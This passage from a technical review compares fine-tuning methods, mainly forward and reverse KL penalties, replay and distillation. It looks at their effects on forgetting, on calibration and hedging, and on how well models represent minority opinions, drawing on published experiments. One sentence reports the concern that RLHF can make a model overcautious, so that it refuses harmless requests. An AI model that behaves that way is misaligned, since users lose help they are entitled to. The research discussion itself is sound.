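| Supervised fine-tuning | Forward KL from the example answers | New task | People or another model |
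| Self-SFT | Forward KL from the base model's correct answers | New task | Base model |
| Reinforcement learning with the standard penalty | Reverse KL to the target distribution | New task | Policy |
| Replay | Forward KL from old data or the base model | Everything else | Stored text or base model |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to cover the distribution of the fine-tuning data rather than the base model's. Of the four methods, only replay directly constrains what the model does on prompts outside the training task.

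### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved from the base model on the new task's prompts, whatever the training method. They tested this on a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all acceptable answers for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

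Because many labellings are correct, a network can reach full accuracy whether it stays close to its earlier behaviour or moves far from it. When forgetting was plotted against KL, runs with different methods and labels fell on the same curve. The next table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explains (R², from a quadratic fit).

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
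| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

For the language models, the fit with forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Forward KL is the best predictor in the table, but reverse KL is almost as good. The distances were measured after training, so we can't infer from these fits whether a forward KL penalty would prevent more forgetting than a reverse KL one.

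Shenfeld and colleagues' most informative run used what they call an oracle. For each picture, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the labels with the wrong parity, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. This is the filtered base model that Kruszewski and colleagues use as a target. Supervised training on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. With this target, a forward KL fit therefore gave the best retention of all.

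Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the base model in reverse KL. The proof assumes that each round of training fits its filtered samples almost exactly, which ordinary small gradient steps don't do. In the earlier example with two correct answers, plain gradient ascent cut the probability of answer B from 25% to about 5%. The resulting policy is about 0.21 nats from the base model, roughly four times the minimum of 0.05. So reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the base model but doesn't reach the minimum distance, which is consistent with the oracle's lead.

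Self-SFT causes severe forgetting, even though it looks like the same oracle for a language model. After self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Its forward KL from the base model was about 39 nats, compared with 4 for GRPO. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, making wrong answers a hundred times rarer would only require a forward KL of about 2 nats. Self-SFT must therefore have moved the model far beyond its nominal target, probably because the model trained repeatedly on at most five sampled answers per prompt. This pulls it towards those exact texts rather than the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less.

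Chen and colleagues tested the law on their own models and found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. They call this moderate and note that self-SFT and ordinary supervised fine-tuning don't always follow the predicted order. KL is a worse guide to forgetting when comparing across tasks. A small Qwen model lost 14 points after self-SFT on MMLU with a KL of only 3.0, while Llama-3.2-1B lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown with a KL of 70.6 nats. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers can have a much larger KL without more forgetting.

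*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. KL correlated moderately with forgetting for models trained on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Both results are weak evidence because there were only six runs for each model and task. For now, the law is best treated as a rough guide for comparing methods on the same task.

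### Penalties on the new task's prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the standard penalty uses the wrong prompts. It measures drift on the current task, whereas forgetting is drift on earlier ones. They prove that the loss of reward on an earlier task is at most

B · √(H · D/2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average forward KL per token from the old policy on the earlier task's prompts. The bound is very strict. With a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, guaranteeing a loss below ten percentage points requires a D of 0.0002 nats. Like the earlier bounds from Pinsker's inequality, it doesn't favour either direction.

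They trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. The table shows a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on each task right after learning it and at the end of the sequence.

| Training | Straight after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
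| GRPO, KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO forgets about half as much as supervised fine-tuning, but its 11-point loss is still large. Luo and colleagues say that the KL penalty doesn't consistently improve final accuracy across their three model sizes. In this table, the penalty adds almost four points, nearly all from the navigation task.

The paper's own method, CPO, penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that these matter most for old behaviour. It uses no divergence during training. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights brought almost no benefit. On outside benchmarks, the CPO model averaged 64.3%, compared with 59.5% before any of this training and 53.1% after GRPO.

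A developer can also add a reverse KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained a small set of added weights on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. In some runs, they also mixed in one passage of ordinary web text per example. The table shows the drop in performance on six general benchmarks and the gain on the new task, averaged over the four model sizes.

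| Penalty strength | Loss, no replay | Gain, no replay | Loss, with web text | Gain, with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Here a mode-seeking penalty on the new task's prompts prevents nearly all of the forgetting, but the model learns less of the new task. A weak penalty combined with web text prevents most of the forgetting without reducing learning. With neither the penalty nor the web text, the largest model forgot the most, and its score on the general benchmarks fell by 20.9 points, to slightly below that of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

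*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the same penalty. It trained Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions with the same three nonzero penalty strengths. The weaker penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the old abilities. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. A penalty on the new task's prompts can protect other skills only through the shared weights, so its success probably depends on how closely those prompts relate to the other skills. Neither experiment tested forward KL.

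### Replay as a mass-covering penalty

Replay applies the constraint directly to prompts outside the training task. When the base model generates the replayed text, replay amounts to a forward KL penalty with the base model as the reference, as with the stored answers in DPH-RL. Replaying real pretraining text instead makes the distribution of that text the reference.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that RLHF made InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with this method, worse on several public benchmarks. OpenAI then used replay, mixing next-word training on pretraining text into the RLHF updates, which reduced these declines more than strengthening the reverse KL penalty did. But the comparison changed the prompts as well as the divergence, because the penalty applied only to the prompts used for RLHF, while pretraining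 text covers nearly everything else.

In the same year, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues proposed a method for fine-tuning with "no catastrophic forgetting", a phrase from their paper's title. They were mainly concerned with a model losing fluency and variety on the task itself. Their method trains the model to match a reweighted version of the base model under forward KL, so the base model's behaviour is part of the target and no replay is necessary.

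Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of replay in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. A forward KL penalty on replayed text led to the least forgetting, and text generated by the model itself worked as well as real pretraining text. Ordinary next-word training on the replayed text was only slightly worse than the KL penalty.

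The gap was much larger when the researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they used another model's pretraining data as a substitute. They also had Llama generate its own text from only the start-of-document marker. A KL penalty on either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge benchmarks. Next-word training on the substitute data increased forgetting, probably because the model had to learn a new distribution as well as the new task.

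With self-generated text, the KL penalty and next-token training have the same average gradient. The penalty's gradient is less noisy because it uses the exact next-token divergence over the full vocabulary, while next-token training uses only the sampled token.

Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated text, but found it too uniform to help much. The two groups may have generated their text differently. Together, their results suggest that the coverage of the replayed text limits how well replay works. Rare knowledge is especially hard to cover. If the base model mentions a fact in one of every million texts, a replay set of 100,000 texts has about a 10% chance of including it.

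Replay also can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model of six million parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that it couldn't learn Spanish without getting worse at English, however strong the penalty was. A model of the same size trained on far less text could learn Spanish and keep its English. This is the theoretical case in which the model family is too limited to match its target. Current models are far larger, and it is unclear how close they are to their limits.

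*The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes replay, which mixes general text from pretraining into fine-tuning, as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, but finds that it is no substitute for including the new material in pretraining. Replay can even help with the new task. In a controlled experiment in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay made the scarce data for the new task as effective as up to 1.87 times as much data without replay. With models of eight billion parameters, it raised accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

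It is still unclear how much of this success comes from forward KL. Marek and colleagues did not test a reverse KL penalty on the same replayed text, and the DPH-RL experiments also lack this control.

Larger models don't seem to avoid forgetting. In an experiment summarized in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), forgetting got worse as models grew from one to seven billion parameters, in line with the results of Riemer and colleagues.

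### Distillation in both directions

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities by minimizing either forward or reverse KL. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. On a benchmark of earlier skills, the smaller student scored 60.1 before training, 55.8 after training with forward KL and 64.3 after training with reverse KL. The pattern was the same on the other benchmark and for the larger student.

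A mass-covering penalty should do the opposite, but the reference here is the teacher, not the student's base model. Forward KL trains the student to cover all of the teacher's answers, including ones the student would never have given. Covering a new reference can displace old behaviour, as in supervised fine-tuning.

Forward KL also helps when the aim is to learn something new. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested forward and reverse KL on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On questions about recent news, which the model could not have known, accuracy reached 38% with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. On a tool-use task that the model could already partly do, the scores were 66% with forward KL and 56% with reverse KL.

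Much of this probably happens because reverse KL pulls only weakly on answers with very low probability. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) offers the same explanation for an advantage of forward KL in its distillation experiments. Forward KL's stronger pull restores lost answers when the reference is the base model. If the reference is instead a teacher with new knowledge, the same pull teaches new answers, and nothing in the loss protects the old ones.

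### Facts that are lost and facts that are no longer volunteered

Most of these experiments measure forgetting with general benchmarks, where scores can fall for reasons other than lost knowledge. Llama 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after supervised training on the arithmetic game Countdown. After GRPO training instead, it was 42.0%. The supervised model probably still had some of what it needed for conversation but had started to treat every prompt like a Countdown problem. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining can bring back abilities that seemed lost.

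To separate the two kinds of loss, Shenfeld and colleagues compared each trained model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the base model's, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and supervised models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. Supervised training had therefore changed more than the format of the answers. But representations can change without the model losing facts, and in the digit experiment, changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly.

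Swift and Psounis (2026) measured factual recall more directly in *KDFP*. They continued training Pythia 1.4B on 100 million tokens of educational web text, in some runs with a larger Pythia model as the teacher. The table shows how often the model then gave the exact answer to questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset.

| Training | TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 7.6% |
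| Next-word training only | 2.4% |
| With forward KL from the teacher | 3.9% |
| With forward KL and matching of some internal activations | 6.4% |
| With a mixed divergence and matching of more activations | 7.6% |

Forward KL alone recovered little of the loss. Adding some of the teacher's internal activations recovered much more with the same divergence. The last row changes both the divergence and the set of activations, so we can't tell from it what the mixed divergence contributed. The benchmark also requires an exact match, so a model that has picked up the style of educational prose may be marked wrong for a correct answer in different words. The score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose slightly over the same next-word training.

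TriviaQA doesn't isolate rare facts either, and none of the experiments described here compares divergences on facts grouped by how often they appear in pretraining text. To make that comparison, researchers would train some models with a forward KL penalty and others with a reverse KL penalty, using the same prompts and reaching the same reward, and then test them on common and rare facts separately. To distinguish facts a model has lost from facts it knows but doesn't state, they would also need to sample many answers to each question, vary the prompts, and apply a test of internal knowledge like the one Gekhman and colleagues used.

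## Comparisons of released models: hedging and calibrated uncertainty

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's confidence on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after post-training (all the fine-tuning that follows pretraining). The probability that the model gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right before post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards. The report also found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training therefore seems to have left the model's knowledge about the same while making its probabilities less reliable.

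Those probabilities are only one form of confidence. A model can also give a confidence level when a user asks for one, such as "80%" or "high", and it may write "I'm not sure, but" without being asked. These three forms can conflict. For example, a model's stated confidence can be 95% for an answer that it gives in only half of its samples.

### Answer probabilities

Companies seldom give outsiders access to the base version of a closed model, so most later comparisons use open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and separately asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error, both in percentage points,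 with the base model first.

| Model | Accuracy | Error, answer probabilities | Error, stated percentage | Error, stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 | 34.8 → 51.3 | 31.6 → 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 | 17.3 → 41.4 | 27.5 → 45.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.2 | 45.4 → 65.4 | 41.2 → 54.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 | 40.4 → 67.6 | 35.9 → 56.7 |
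| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 42.1 | 45.6 → 71.3 | 34.5 → 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 | 52.1 → 67.7 | 33.6 → 45.6 |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated, but the loss of calibration varied a lot. The calibration error of the answer probabilities rose by 5 points for the larger Llama model and by 36 for the smaller Gemma model. The tuned Gemma's accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100%, which suggests that it puts nearly all of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

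Tuned models normally run inside a chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the tuned models without the template. Tuning alone raised the error in answer probabilities by 13 points on average, and the template added about 3 more.

Multiple-choice letters are convenient for testing calibration, but models don't usually answer that way. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore tested open questions, using their method of grouping sampled replies by meaning, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

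One explanation for the base models' calibration is the loss used in pretraining. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the pretraining loss, so training tends to remove the error, provided the model can tell in advance what it is likely to answer. Reward maximization has no such correction. Results from three versions of Mistral-7B fit this explanation. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained with DPO was badly overconfident.

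*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning made many measures of uncertainty worse on multiple-choice questions, but that some measures improved when the model could answer freely. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the chat model's answers depended more on the question's phrasing. The base model was already well calibrated on individual phrasings. Some of a chat model's apparent strong confidence may therefore be specific to one wording of the question.

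### Stated confidence

Base models are already poor at stating their confidence. When the models in the table stated it as a percentage, the base models had errors of 17 to 52 points and the tuned models 41 to 71. For comparison, a model that declared itself 100% sure of every MMLU option would have an error of 75 points, because only a quarter of the options are correct.

Some of the tuned models' calibration error depends on whether an answer appears to come from the model or the user. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the answer from the model's message to the user's, the tuned models' stated confidence fell by 18 percentage points on average, and calibration error fell by about the same amount. That is close to the 21.5 points that tuning had added. Changing the prompt can therefore undo much of the miscalibration, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the model's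 ability to estimate whether its answers are correct.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked at the RLHF step by itself. On common-sense questions, models with only supervised fine-tuning stated a range of confidence levels from 0 to 10. After RLHF or DPO, they mostly stated the highest levels.

Leng and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF degrades calibration, but in their results for Llama3-8B, it lowered calibration error in nine of twelve tests. On grade-school math with written reasoning, for example, the error fell from 44 to 26 points while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which here gives 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. The model was almost always certain in both cases, and its calibration improved only because it was right more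 often. Calibration error can therefore fall while a model becomes more confident, so a comparison that reports the error without the accuracy can mislead in either direction.

### Hedging phrases

The evidence on hedging phrases is older. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine chat models MMLU questions with dozens of different prompts. When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence level, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Across the other prompts, 20% of answers contained a phrase like "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. Of the answers with a confident phrase, 47% were wrong.

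On the same prompts, the base GPT-3 model and the version with supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they expressed certainty. After RLHF, the pattern reversed. Llama 2 changed in the same way between its base and chat versions. Developers may have adjusted how their models hedge since 2023, so these proportions may no longer hold.

### Why fine-tuning favours confidence

A reward for correct answers pushes towards overconfidence even if nobody dislikes hedging. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a group of questions and B to the rest, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, it is calibrated and scores 58%, but it would score 70% by always answering A.

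Because the model can't distinguish the questions, the formula for the optimum applies to the whole group, using the average rewards of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At β = 0.1, the target gives A a probability of 99.2% under a reverse KL penalty and 93.7% under forward KL. Both are far too high. To keep A at 75%, the developer would need a β of about 1.6 with reverse KL or 1.5 with forward KL, many times the values in most of the experiments described here. The reward causes the overconfidence, and although the mass-covering penalty reduces it a little, only a very strong penalty keeps it small.

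Training can also remove hedging phrases and stated confidence if the reward model scores replies without them slightly higher. For two replies that differ only in an opening "I'm not sure", the exponential in the reverse KL formula turns a small difference in score into a large change in how often each appears. If the base model hedges in 40% of its replies and the plain version scores 0.2 higher, then at β = 0.05 the target hedges in 1.2% of replies under reverse KL and 8.6% under forward KL. Doubling β raises the reverse KL figure to 8.3%, so strengthening the reverse KL penalty would preserve about as much hedging as switching to forward KL.

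The penalty depends on how likely a phrase is, not on what it means. If the base model hedges in half of its replies and fine-tuning cuts that a hundredfold, the reverse KL is 0.66 nats and the forward KL is 1.96. The figures would be the same for an equally common greeting that became a hundred times rarer. In a long reply, where changes of style alone can add several nats, the loss of a hedge is hard to notice in the total.

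### Reward models that mark down uncertainty

The preference for plain wording seems to start with the people who rate the answers. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets and found hedges in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

This difference is small, but a reward model trained on those datasets showed a much larger one. Zhou and colleagues had it score opening phrases as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82, and hedges −1.86. If the reward were not rescaled, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording would reduce the odds of hedging by a factor of about 360, even under a reverse KL penalty with β = 1.

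Those replies contained no answer, so the test couldn't show whether a correct answer makes up for a hedge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five reward models on four sets of questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and comparing the scores. In the table, the "penalty" is the drop in how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one when only the correct answer contains the hedge.

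| Reward model | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one (MMLU) | Penalty, points | Penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 46.0% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 55.6% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.8% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46.3% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The average penalty is 22.6 points. The DeBERTa model, the one Zhou and colleagues examined, has the smallest penalty of the five, though it also started with lower accuracy. The newer reward models do better on standard benchmarks and penalize hedging more.

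A reward model should score a plain correct answer above a hedged one, but these models mark down hedges whether or not they can identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer higher 99.7% of the time on questions it could judge correctly, and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. For wrong answers on the same test, it scored the hedged version higher only 2.4% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to drop its hedges everywhere.

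For the correction in the last column, Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in the reward model's internal activations between paired answers that differed only in the hedge, then removed that component before computing the score. The penalty almost vanished, and average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a policy with the corrected scores, so their results don't show how much hedging would return.

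Reward models are also biased toward high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues attached random high or low confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models they tested consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high scores, even when people had rejected the answer.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

If the reward is the cause, changing it is the obvious remedy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that developers optimize what they measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added it to the reward directly. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

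reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established way of grading forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

A model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the exact probability that it is right. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it states 100%. Under the ordinary reward, it would earn 0.70 on average whatever confidence it stated.

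The logarithmic score would not work here in place of the Brier score. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states that confidence would get −0.19 on average, but it could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information to answer. The table shows accuracy and the calibration error of the stated confidence, in percentage points. The classifier in the third row is a second large model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

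| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Accuracy on six other tests | Error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

After ordinary training, the model's accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA added up to 100%, so its stated confidence was near 100% on every question. Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced the calibration error to 3 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the calibration error was 10 points with the Brier score and 26 without it. On unfamiliar tests, the calibration error with the Brier score was 21 points, which is still high but less than half the error after ordinary training.

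The new method also prompts the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. Adding the discussion step to the ordinary model only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 37 to 34 points, and removing it from the new model raised the error from 3 to 9.

None of these runs used a KL penalty, so the choice of divergence can't explain the improvement. A penalty might even have limited it, because the base model's stated confidence was off by 53 points on HotpotQA, and a policy that matched the base model exactly would have kept that error.

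Leng and colleagues developed two remedies for RLHF, where no program can check the answers. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other removes the confidence statement before scoring, then adjusts the score to

score + 2 · (score − recent average) · (s − ½)

where s is the stated confidence. Above-average answers earn more if the model sounds sure, and below-average ones earn more if it sounds unsure. On the common-sense questions, Llama3-8B's calibration error without written reasoning was 17 points after ordinary RLHF, 12 with the retrained reward model and 5 with the adjusted score. Accuracy barely changed.

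Unlike the Brier score, the adjusted score doesn't reward a model for stating its actual confidence. It is linear in s, so the highest reward always comes from stating 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model expects to beat the average.

The reward can also come from the model's own probabilities. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) favours reasoning that leads to an answer the model produces with high token-level confidence. It reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice tests without a loss of accuracy.

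### Calibrating a model after alignment

Developers who have only the finished model can repair its calibration with further fine-tuning. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open RLHF or DPO models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letters. Calibration error fell from 14.2–20.1 points to 2.4–6.5 on questions from the same sources, and from 8.5–13.3 points to 2.3–6.9 on a separate science test. Adjusting the sampling temperature, a standard remedy that needs less compute, left an error of 6.0–11.3 points on the original sources.

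The models kept most of what they had learned from alignment. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the repaired models won against their earlier versions 46% to 62% of the time. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose slightly.

The main loss in this method trains the model to imitate the correct letters. This is a forward KL fit, like the pretraining loss that Nakkiran and colleagues credit for calibration. In a sense, then, forward KL does protect calibration, but here the reference distribution is the truth. Forward KL from the base model, or from a target that a biased reward has distorted, does not guarantee the same protection.

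Xiao and colleagues tested only the probabilities of answer letters. A model could pass their test and still state 100% confidence whenever someone asks how sure it is, or never hedge in conversation.

### Why these comparisons don't isolate the divergence

Comparing a released model before and after post-training can't show that the standard reverse KL penalty caused its overconfidence, because the two versions also differ in training data, reward, number of training stages and prompt format. Even the three related Mistral models differ in more than one respect, because supervised fine-tuning and DPO use different data and losses. Overconfidence can also arise without a KL penalty, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment, where ordinary training without one produced near-total certainty.

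Differences between developers are also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues chose a DPO-trained variant of Llama-3.1-8B for their experiments because the official model was already fairly well calibrated. The training recipe evidently has a large effect on calibration, but any of many choices in it could be responsible.

A proper test would train copies of one base model on the same data and reward, vary only the divergence, compare the copies at equal reward, and measure all three forms of confidence. The calibration experiment by Wang and colleagues is the closest to this, but it measured only confidence about people's preferences and didn't rank the divergences.

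### When the base model's hedging isn't worth keeping

A base model's hedges partly reflect the style of its training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) found that in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tend to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty tend to accompany questions. A model that imitates such text may write "I think" because people answering questions online do, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong.

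Base models can also be underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues let them reason step by step through mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. A penalty that preserved this spread would preserve the underconfidence. OpenAI writes in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that RLHF could also make a model too cautious, so that it hedged excessively or refused harmless requests.

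Zhou and colleagues tested how hedges affect people's decisions with a trivia game in which participants could accept an AI's answer or choose to look it up. Participants accepted plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as emphatically confident ones, and chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers. A hedge on a correct answer therefore wastes the user's time, and a plain wrong answer usually misleads. When the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, participants made good decisions in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the AI's wording had become reliable by then. They made good decisions in 98% of the later rounds when the five answers were instead correct but needlessly hedged.

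The most useful model would hedge when it is likely to be wrong and speak plainly otherwise. Suppose a base model hedges in half of its replies to every question, whether or not it knows the answer. A policy that hedges on exactly the questions it gets wrong and a policy that never hedges are both log 2 (0.69 nats) away from that base model under reverse KL, and both infinitely far from it under forward KL.

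## Minority viewpoints: surveys of models and experiments with divided raters

Researchers usually measure the opinions a language model expresses by giving it poll questions and comparing its answers with people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls. They recorded the probability each of nine models gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

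Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. It depends on how far a model's probability would have to move along the answer scale to produce a match, so confusing "a great deal" with "a fair amount" lowers the score less than confusing it with "not at all". The table shows scores for four OpenAI models. The first two are base models, the third learned by imitating human-written answers, and the fourth also went through reinforcement learning.

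| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.711 |

From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score for very conservative people fell about twice as far as the score for very liberal people. The later model usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The opinions of all 60 groups were closer to the general public's than any model's answers were.

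Reverse KL can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-001, whose training was a forward KL fit, scored almost as low as text-davinci-003.

### Did base models represent minorities in the first place?

The model with the best scores in the table is ada, which has only 350 million parameters, and this is a reason to doubt that a high score means good representation. Suppose people's answers on a four-point scale divide 40/30/20/10. A model that chooses at random scores 0.83, and a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. A base model can therefore look representative because its answers are close to random, and fine-tuning can lower the score just by making the model favor one answer more strongly.

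*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey that asks about matters such as health insurance and employment. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and smaller models in particular tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. Averaged over all orderings, the base models' answers were close to uniform and no closer to the census than random choices would be. The groups that the models seemed to represent best were simply those whose own answers were most evenly divided.

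Near-uniform answers overrepresent small minorities and underrepresent large majorities. On a yes-or-no question, a view that 10% of people hold would appear in about half of the replies. If fine-tuning cut that share to 10%, the model would move away from its base model and closer to public opinion.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told the models which distribution to follow, such as 70% A and 30% B, so the models didn't have to guess what people think. They sampled 200 answers for each of five distributions and measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the distribution.

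| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Choosing uniformly at random would give an average distance of 0.18 on these five distributions, and always repeating one of the most likely answers would give 0.54. The base models did no better than random choice, and the tuned Qwen model did no better than repeating a single answer. Fine-tuning clearly narrowed the range of answers, but the base models' range was already inaccurate.

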